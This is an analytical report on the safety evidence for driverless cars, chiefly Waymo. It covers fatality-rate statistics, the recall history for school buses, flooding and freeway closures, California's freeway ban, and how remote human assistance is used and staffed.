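Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three described earlier, the distance is about 3 divided by the death rate per mile, λ:

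$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below the benchmark. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, so it must have passed that distance in the first days of July.

It may not have passed the test, because each death raises the distance required. The last column is calculated on the assumption that Waymo keeps adding 50 million miles a quarter.

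| Deaths so far | Miles needed | Waymo reaches this distance in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 435 million | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | 578 million | Early 2028 |
| 3 | 711 million | Autumn 2028 |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of automated cars in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone, so its site combines them with serious-injury crashes. About three crashes fell into that combined category by June 2026, so probably between zero and three were fatal. The table shows how much difference the exact number makes.

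The benchmark fits robotaxis poorly. It averages all American roads, including rural highways and freeways, while Waymo's mileage here is on city streets. It also uses different units, as described above. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national rate spreads that death over both cars' miles, while a robotaxi fleet's rate counts the whole death against the fleet's miles alone. A fleet of average safety would therefore record more than 1.09, so the test is harder to pass than it looks.

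Showing that a rate is below a limit is also much easier than measuring it. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a Poisson count is roughly 1.96 divided by its square root. At the benchmark rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Waymo would need more than 40 years at its present pace, and its software would have changed hundreds of times by then. All these calculations treat miles driven on old software as evidence about new software. That is defensible if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the combined total can't show whether this is true.

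Researchers therefore study injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones probably also kills fewer people. But this is an inference, and it could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that was unusually lethal.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

The Los Angeles Times notes that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim their technology is safer than human drivers. So far, only Waymo has published enough data for outsiders to test its claim.

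Tesla's 10 million autonomous miles would already allow a useful comparison with human drivers if they were all driverless. Over that distance in Austin, human drivers would have about 34 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark. If Tesla's cars had 10, the interval would run from about 5 to 18, well below the human figure. But it isn't clear whether the total includes supervised driving. Safety drivers prevent some crashes that the software would have had, so including supervised miles would make the software look safer than it is. A crash count alone also means little because Tesla's fleet has grown so fast. It had 420 automated vehicles registered in Texas on 4 September 2026, according to *NHTSA, Tesla'nın Cybercab'leri için soruşturma başlattı*, and 1,507 by mid-November.

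The federal investigation of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, concerns the car's certification, not crashes. NHTSA opened it on 3 September, the day the car entered commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit, covering about 1,000 vehicles, of how Tesla decided that the car complies with federal safety standards, some of which were written for cars with driver controls. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, sees no reasonable reading of the rules under which the car could comply. He may be right, but a car that breaks a rule about brake pedals can still detect pedestrians well. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* says such an audit doesn't allege misconduct.

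NHTSA closed a similar audit of Zoox in August 2025. Zoox then obtained an exemption from some of the standards and began charging passengers in July 2026. It had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, but calculating a crash rate would also require its mileage, and its fleet is too small to provide a precise rate soon. If each of its roughly 100 cars drove 100 miles a day and crashed as often per mile as Waymo's did in that study, Zoox would have about five such crashes a year.

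Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of the crashes reported by Cruise, which no longer operates, to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise's crashes may have been more severe, or the company may just have reported fewer trivial ones. A crash rate could help settle the question, but the researchers couldn't calculate one because they had no comparable mileage data.

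Crash counts are missing for China, which doesn't appear to have a public register like NHTSA's. NHTSA's order names Pony AI and Baidu's American subsidiary, but it applies only to crashes on American roads. Baidu's cars drive about 21 million miles a quarter. At Waymo's rate, they would have about 14 injury crashes in that distance, enough for a rough estimate of Baidu's crash rate within a year if the company published them in a consistent form.

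Better reporting would make it easier to assess all of these companies. IIHS president David Harkey said that driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for improvements to federal monitoring. His researchers had to read every crash narrative by hand, which they consider unsustainable as the fleets grow. A national requirement to report miles would help more than any other single change, because crash rates could then be calculated from the counts that companies already file.

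### Why fewer crashes need not mean fewer perception errors

A perception error leads to a crash only if something is close enough at that moment to collide with the car and the rest of the software fails to compensate. Crashes also have many other causes. If a company taught its cars to slow down near crossings and leave larger gaps, and then released an update that made perception worse, its crash rate could still fall.

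| Per million miles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 10 | 20 |
| Share of those errors that end in a crash | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| Crashes from perception errors | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Other crashes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| All crashes | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The crash rate falls by 29% while perception errors double. Passengers and pedestrians are safer, which is what matters most to them. But an engineer would be wrong to conclude from the lower crash rate that perception had improved, and the cars might do badly on a faster road, where slowing down offers less protection.

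Other drivers also strongly affect the total. Teoh and colleagues found that automated cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, 73 of about 156 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, which include those in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but had only 40% fewer crashes in which another vehicle hit them from behind. Some of these rear impacts might result from false alarms, if the robotaxi braked for a hazard that wasn't there and the driver behind couldn't stop. Others happen when the robotaxi correctly stops for a pedestrian. Both are counted as the same crash type, so the totals can't separate them.

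Pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes are more revealing, because a car that often failed to see people or fixed objects ought to hit them often. By March 2026, Waymo had six crashes with injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 81, and two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 60. This is strong evidence that perception failures on city streets seldom lead to such injuries, but much weaker evidence of a trend. Between the March and June updates, Waymo's advantage over human drivers rose from 84% to 86% for crashes with cyclists and fell from 84% to 82% for crashes with motorcyclists, but one or two more or fewer crashes are enough to cause changes of that size.

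Errors that cause no collision don't affect the crash rate. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026 without hitting anything. California's regulator treated this as part of a recurring pattern that earlier fixes hadn't ended, while Waymo's published advantage in injury crashes stood at 82%. These findings are compatible because the crash comparison leaves out freeways and an empty work zone has nobody in it to hit.

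## Do errors stay corrected after a software fix?

Safety recalls cover some errors that crash rates leave out. Each filing describes the remedy, so outsiders can check whether the error recurred after the fix. Waymo's recalls since 2024 have had mixed results. Its cars seem to have largely stopped hitting chains and gates, but they kept passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes after the company updated the whole fleet.

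### What a recall records

US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA and the public once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. The duty applies even if the company has already repaired every vehicle, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo owns its cars and updates them wirelessly, so it has often finished the repair before it notifies NHTSA.

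| Filed | Number | Hazard | Vehicles | Remedy complete | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 24E013 | Towed vehicle | 444 | 12 January 2024 | None known |
| June 2024 | 24E049 | Utility pole | 672 | 6 June 2024 | None known |
| May 2025 | 25E034 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | 26 December 2024 | None known |
| December 2025 | 25E084 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 | Yes, into 2026 |
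| May 2026 | 26E026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits only, 20 April 2026 | Apparently, in May 2026 |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 | 11 incidents in October and November 2026 |
| November 2026 | 26E086 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Unfinished at filing | Freeway service suspended |
| November 2026 | 26E087 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 | None known |

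The number of recalled vehicles rose tenfold mainly because the fleet grew. A software defect usually affects every car in the fleet, so the size of a recall is a poor guide to how serious the defect is.

The lack of known recurrences is weak evidence that a fix worked. If a car misjudges another towed pickup but has room to pass, the error leaves no public record. Waymo also finished the hand-signal update only two weeks before it announced that recall, so there has been little time for the error to recur.

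The descriptions of the remedies come from Waymo. NHTSA does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If a defect seems to persist, the agency can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA. NHTSA asked about seven of the collisions in May 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more in the discussions that followed.

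Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, so the cause could have been perception, planning or both. NBC Washington describes the barriers as hard to see, which is plausible for a thin chain. But NHTSA officials wrote that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*.

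Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA asked about it. The company improved the software in stages. The final release, dated 7 November 2024, reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, while the fleet was still being updated, and Waymo did not say whether that car had the new version. It claimed only that the release had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

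A rough calculation supports that claim. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, and had hit a barrier about once every 3 million miles. They passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so they had perhaps driven another 25 million when Waymo filed the recall in May. At the old rate, they would have had about eight more collisions over that distance, but the filing mentions none after 11 December. If there really were none, chance is a poor explanation, because a Poisson count with a mean of eight is zero only about once in 3,000 times.

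The weakness in this argument is that Waymo listed only the collisions it had discussed with NHTSA and never said that collisions had stopped. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the federal investigation ended after the software updates. This suggests that the agency was satisfied, but it doesn't provide a count of collisions. Searching the federal crash records since January 2025 for chains and gates would be a better test than anything in the recall filing.

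### An update that made cars leave school buses too soon

The school bus recall concerned a fault that Waymo introduced with a software update. Its cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, so if the software determines that a car is in a bus's way, it may move the car to let the bus through. This is useful when a city bus is trying to pull out.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said in its filing that the rule about obstructing buses had existed before the release, but caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

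The car had already detected the bus and begun to yield to it, so a better camera would not have prevented this. The car's prediction was wrong, and a planning rule that had worked with the old predictions turned that error into a dangerous movement.

Such faults are easy to miss if engineers test each module separately, because the new predictions might be more accurate on average and the planning rule had not changed. A test of the whole system could also miss the fault if it checked only that the car stopped for the bus, since the car did stop. To catch the fault, the simulation had to continue until the bus put away its stop arm. Waymo didn't explain in the filing why its tests missed the fault.

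Waymo didn't find the fault during the staged release either. It began with a limited release in August and installed the software widely in mid-September. The first event it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next regular release. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

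NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same day, 22 September, that may be the one in Waymo's filing. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus, halted, then drove round the front of the bus and away past its left side. Children were getting off at the time. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called a September school bus incident an "edge case". By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, which made that description hard to defend.

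The August release probably doesn't account for all of these incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six in Atlanta since May 2025, and the new software can't have caused any that took place before 20 August. Waymo's filing refers to "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that its cars had sometimes done so before. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, but the two school districts had recorded 25 incidents between them. Some of the other incidents may not have led to a citation, but some may have had a different cause, and fixing the August fault would not necessarily prevent those.

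A Cruise car's collision with a bus in March 2023 also followed a software change. The company's second recall that year, issued after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, addressed a different fault, so it was not prompted by a failure of the first repair.

### Did the school bus fix work?

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. On 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. A Waymo car was driving in Austin at 7:55 on a school morning the following January.

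By then, Austin officials had listed at least five violations that occurred after Waymo told them it had updated the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. These violations don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo installed the update over 12 days and some of the cars may not have received it yet. But Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, and the district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January, well after the installation had finished.

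The 12 January incident was at least partly a human error. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus, sent a remote worker a question about it, and drove on after receiving the wrong answer. The software's first response was therefore correct, but its confidence in what it had detected was too low for it to stay stopped without help.

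On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update. NHTSA wants to find out what caused these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

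The update didn't eliminate the behaviour, but it may still have made it less common. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks. The period since the fix is much longer and the fleet is larger, so the cars have had many more chances to pass a school bus. The incident counts in the table are invented, and the weeks and miles are rough estimates.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
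|---|---|---|
| Weeks with school in session | 9 | 36 |
| Miles driven per week | 2 million | 3 million |
| Incidents | 15 | 25 |
| Incidents per million miles | 0.83 | 0.23 |

Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but the rate has fallen by nearly three-quarters. Whether that would count as a success depends on what Waymo promised. The drop would be a real benefit to children, but the remedy was supposed to stop cars from driving off too early, and 25 more incidents would mean that it often failed to.

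The best measure would be the number of illegal passes per school bus encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Reuters gives no such figure in its account of the new query.

Waymo responded to the query by saying that its cars have received no citations since March 2026. Citations miss some violations because they generally require a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, and the first event that Waymo traced to the August fault didn't lead to one. Schools were also closed for much of the summer, so the autumn term is more informative. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025, and 12 weeks of school at that rate would have produced about 18 there alone. If buses still carry cameras and the district still issues citations as readily as before,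 zero citations across all of Waymo's cities would be good evidence of improvement.

The evidence suggests that the November 2025 update only partly fixed the problem and that performance improved later, perhaps through further software changes or better answers from remote staff. In December 2025, however, Waymo claimed that the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

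That may be a low standard. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, at least one before the Waymo did. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps estimate the overall danger to children, but it can't show whether the defect is gone.

The official counts of affected cars also differ. NHTSA estimated 2,000 when it opened its first investigation in October 2025. Waymo's December recall covered 3,067, based on its own records of each car's software, and the new query covers 2,895. The first figure was an early estimate, so it doesn't conflict with the later ones. The gap of 172 between the other two is harder to explain, because both are given as the number of affected cars that Waymo had updated by 17 November 2025. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895, while Waymo's filing gives 3,067. Waymo may have corrected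 its count, or NHTSA may have left out cars that are no longer in service. The gap is less than 6%, too small to affect any conclusion about the fix.

### Flooded roads

The Waymo car that drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 had detected the water and slowed down, but it didn't stop. The road's speed limit was 40 miles an hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also filed by Waymo, defines the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

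Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but in deep water the car can float. A car 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide displaces about 890 kilograms of water for every 10 centimetres the water rises above its floor. If little water gets in, a car weighing 2.2 tonnes would start to float at about 25 centimetres above the floor, and its tyres would lose grip before that. Because the software couldn't determine the depth with certainty, the car needed to stop or turn back whenever there was a serious chance the water was too deep.

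Waymo first responded, on the day of the incident, by using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to issue a recall. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, it noted that the remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

A restriction of this kind shrinks the operational design domain without changing how the car drives. Waymo could apply it to 3,791 vehicles in a day, but it protects a car only if the company knows in advance where the water will be. If a blocked drain floods an underpass that Waymo's weather controls treat as safe, the car will handle the water no better than it did before the restriction.

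The restrictions apparently weren't enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. CBS News doesn't give the speed limits on those streets. If they were slow city streets, the April restrictions may not have covered them, and Waymo's definition of the defect wouldn't have either. That would mean the company had defined the problem too narrowly.

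How the cars behave when they unexpectedly encounter deep water will show whether the fix has lasted. A year without flooded robotaxis could mean that the software now stops the cars for deep water, or that Waymo suspended service whenever heavy rain was forecast.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began its freeway service on 12 November 2025. Its other co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described freeway driving as "very easy to learn but very hard to master", and an engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, warned that construction and police activity could be different on freeways, according to Baron. The cars later had problems with both construction and police activity.

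The table shows the known incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones, along with what the company had changed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Latest change before them |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | None |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | None |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Better handling of freeway closures, after the April incidents |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software remedy, completed 29 June |
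| 9 November | 3 | New limits on freeway driving, from 6 November |

Waymo made three sets of changes, and its cars drove into closed lanes again after each. The first set may have failed because it addressed a different error. A list of planned ramp closures might have helped with the missed signs in Phoenix, but it would not have kept the Bay Area cars from driving between cones.

The June fix was broader. Waymo wrote that the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. These changes covered both causes Waymo had named. The incidents in October and November mean that at least one of those causes persisted, or that there was another.

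Waymo said it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July, starting with Phoenix on 29 July. Most likely, the cars drove without paying passengers for the first month. If so, the first known incident after the fix came about two months after public service resumed, but the published count begins on 1 October, so there could have been earlier ones.

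The dates in November are also unclear. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), describing Waymo's filing for recall 26E086, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Infobae (2026) also reports 11 incidents, with three on 9 November. But according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles dates the incident near Burlingame, which also involved three cars, to 5 November.

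These were probably two separate events. The Burlingame cars fit within the first eight incidents, and the three on 9 November came after Waymo had changed its limits on freeway driving. But one of the dates may be wrong, and both accounts may describe the same three cars. The total would then still be 11, but it would be unclear whether the November limits had failed within three days.

### Did the June remedy make freeway driving any better?

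Incidents rose from 0.48 per week of freeway service before the June remedy to 0.73 after it. There were 13 incidents before the remedy, when Waymo had offered freeway rides for about 27 weeks up to the May pause, and 11 after it, in about 15 weeks of rides following the July return. The rate per mile could have fallen only if Waymo's cars drove more than 52% more freeway miles per week in the later period.

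That is possible. Waymo's total mileage rose from about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 to nearly 4 million in mid-2026, and it added freeway service in Miami in May and Austin in September. But Waymo hasn't published its freeway miles separately, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per freeway mile.

Even if we knew the miles driven, the Poisson intervals used for crash rates would be too narrow, because these incidents came in groups. Every Waymo that passes a closure on the same night encounters the same cones, so incidents involving seven cars in one night may be closer to one independent failure than to seven.

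A simple correction is to group the incidents by closure. If *n*ₖ cars entered closure *k*, and closures that confuse the software turn up at random, the standard error of the total number of cars is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_k n_k^2}$$

If all the cars on a given day in spring met the same closure, the 13 incidents form groups of 1, 5 and 7, and the standard error is √75, or about 8.7, compared with 3.6 if the incidents were independent. If the 11 incidents in the later period consisted of two groups of three and five single incidents, the standard error is 4.8. The drop of 2 incidents therefore has a standard error of about 10, so the counts are compatible with a large improvement, no change or a clear deterioration.

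The remedy looks worse if we count closures instead of cars. On the same assumption, there were three bad closures in spring and between three and seven in autumn, depending on whether the five other cars met the same closure or different ones. These numbers are also too small to prove anything, but they don't show the apparent progress seen in the count of cars.

The size of a group also depends on things other than perception. After one car enters a closure, Waymo could keep others out by warning the whole fleet. The drop from a group of seven in May to groups of three in November might mean that Waymo had become faster at spreading the warning, or only that fewer of its cars were passing. Faster warnings would improve safety, but they would not make the first car's software any better at interpreting cones.

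To measure how well the software handles closures, Waymo would have to count how many different closures its cars passed correctly as well as how many they entered. News reports don't cover cars that stay out of closed lanes, and there might be thousands of those successes.

### The police traffic break

In the rolling roadblock mentioned earlier, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November while workers cleared debris. Video shows a driverless Waymo speeding past the slower traffic and trying to get round the patrol cars, according to Freedom Bunker. Several officers had to block its path with their cars before it stayed back.

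The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280, where there were no roadworks and police cars were weaving across open lanes. It isn't clear from the published accounts what the car detected, but patrol cars with flashing lights are conspicuous, so it seems more likely that the software failed to interpret their movements than that it failed to detect them.

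This incident shows that a correct fix can still be too narrow. A driverless car should stay behind police who are controlling traffic, whether in a construction zone, at a crash or beside a fallen ladder. If engineers correct the behaviour only in the setting where they first saw it, they may have to correct it again in another.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, nearly a year after Waymo's freeway service began, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It announced the order on 17 November, but Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in all its markets on the day the order took effect, Kelety reported.

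The DMV was using a new power. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it restrict part of a company's driverless operation on safety grounds, according to Freedom Bunker. In 2023, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. With Waymo, it could remove the cars from the roads where they had failed and leave the city service running. A regulator is likely to act sooner if it doesn't have to shut down the whole service.

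According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and emphasised that the recent ones had caused no collisions or injuries. "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with 24 incidents in seven months. The absence of collisions is better evidence in Waymo's favour, but 11 incidents are too few to show that such errors are nearly harmless. Even if a quarter of all entries into closed lanes led to a collision, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 11. The groups weaken the evidence further, because three cars following one another past the same empty stretch of roadworks are hardly three separate tests.

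The ban has no end date. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, and the DMV will then decide whether to let them return. The DMV's published statements don't specify how well the cars must perform. That leaves the DMV some discretion, but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the next fix has met a higher standard than the last.

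Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. By the rule of three, its cars would have to pass about 3,000 closures without an error to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. The closures would have to vary in their cones, signs, lighting and traffic as they do on real roads, because repeated passes of the same roadworks in one night would add much less evidence.

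## How much human help do driverless cars use today, and how well does it work?

Waymo now tests on freeways only with a trained specialist at the wheel, but its cars on city streets usually have nobody inside who can take over. When the software in one of those cars can't determine what to do, it can request help from a person in an office, who may be on another continent. This help can keep a perception error out of the public record, because a remote worker may identify what the software could not, and the car then drives on without a crash, a recall or a report. In 2026 a US senator asked seven American companies how often their cars need such help, and all seven refused to say.

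### Who is watching, and what they can do

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | Watches the road and can steer or brake at any time | Tesla's robotaxis in California |
| Passenger-seat monitor | Front passenger seat | Watches the road and can stop the car, but not steer it | Tesla's first robotaxi rides in Austin, in 2025 |
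| Remote driver | Elsewhere | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Tesla, as a last resort |
| Remote assistant | Elsewhere | Answers the car's questions or suggests a path, while the car drives itself | Waymo and Zoox |
| Fleet monitor | Operations centre | Looks for problems that affect many cars, and restricts or withdraws them | Waymo's incident managers |

Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its remote staff can advise a truck but never control it. Waymo told Markey much the same about its cars in its own letter, and added that its agents respond to requests without continuously watching any vehicle.

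Tesla gives its remote staff more control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the outside lane of a fast road, an agent can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

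Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the industry is putting off the question of who is accountable for them. The distinction between advising and driving is still useful, because an adviser's slow connection is much less dangerous than a driver's. But Koopman is right that the important question is whether the car and the assistant are safe together. Even an assistant who doesn't control the car directly can set it moving by answering a yes-or-no question wrongly.

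### What happens during one request

If a driverless car's software can't determine, for example, whether a van ahead is parked or waiting in traffic, it sends a request to a human agent. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed without help. Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question.

At Zoox, the agent can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned next move. Motional, another robotaxi developer, shows its agents the view from the outside cameras and sensors, but not the cabin. The agent may have to answer a question, approve the car's plan or suggest another one, such as two lane changes to get past the van. Some requests aren't about driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

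The car then compares any suggested path with what its sensors currently detect. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path.

Whether a car waits for a human agent's answer depends on the request. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers. But less than three weeks earlier, Waymo (2026) had told California's utilities regulator that cars requesting help at a dark traffic light wait for the reply. Both statements can be true if most requests are precautions and only a few leave the car stuck, in which case those few are the best measure of how much the car depends on people.

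The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo. Little of that is network delay, which has a median in each direction of about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 90 metres in the five seconds a person might need to look at the scene and reply. A remote assistant therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and the car has to be safe without an answer.

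*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats network delay as a serious risk. It found typical delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, and it cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This is relevant to Tesla, although at its remote-driving limit of 10 miles an hour, a car moves only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Delay matters much less for a stationary car waiting for advice.

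Remote staff also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane, and an agent in Michigan called the emergency services. The agent later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### The staffing figures that companies have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely in the United States.

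That works out to 43 cars per agent, but many of the cars are parked or charging at any given time. If they average 15 miles an hour on the road, driving 4 million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours. On average, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or about 23 per agent. Nobody could properly watch 23 cars at once, so the figures support Waymo's claim that its agents don't monitor the cars continuously.

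Waymo has 70 remote operators on duty at a time, a figure that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports as the total it employs. Filling 70 seats around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, which would need nearly 300 people working 40 hours each.

The number of agents isn't enough to work out how often the cars request help. Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds, the cars make about one request every 6 miles if agents are busy half the time, or one every 28 miles if they are busy a tenth of the time. Either is possible, because Waymo has to keep spare agents for busy periods.

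In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars had been asking for help every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said they received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At an average of 10 miles an hour, a car takes 27 minutes to travel 4.5 miles, so those figures imply about half a minute to a minute of help per request. But the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) notes that Cruise didn't disclose how long unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed they lasted from minutes to hours.

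Tesla's remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto, and Zoox's work in several centres in the United States, but neither company says in its letter how many it has. In China, Pony AI told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars. That can't be compared directly with Waymo's figure of 43, because the ratio depends on whether a company counts its whole fleet or only the cars on the road. Waymo also says in its letter that some American and Chinese companies use remote driving, though as a competitor it is not the best source for this.

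### Which figures would show that cars need less help?

Waymo says that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests for human help per mile, but it treats the numbers as a trade secret. It also argues that the number of requests isn't important for understanding how well the software performs. That is partly fair, because cautious software may request help it doesn't need. But if Waymo counted requests the same way each year, the trend would still be informative.

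Motional has disclosed how the mix of its cars' requests for remote help has changed, but not how the total has changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 that had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. The software probably did get better at passing obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether it needs less help overall. Suppose there were originally 100 requests per thousand miles, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, the total has dropped to fewer than 11. If they grew to 94, the total is still 100.

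| Measure | Main weakness if used alone | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
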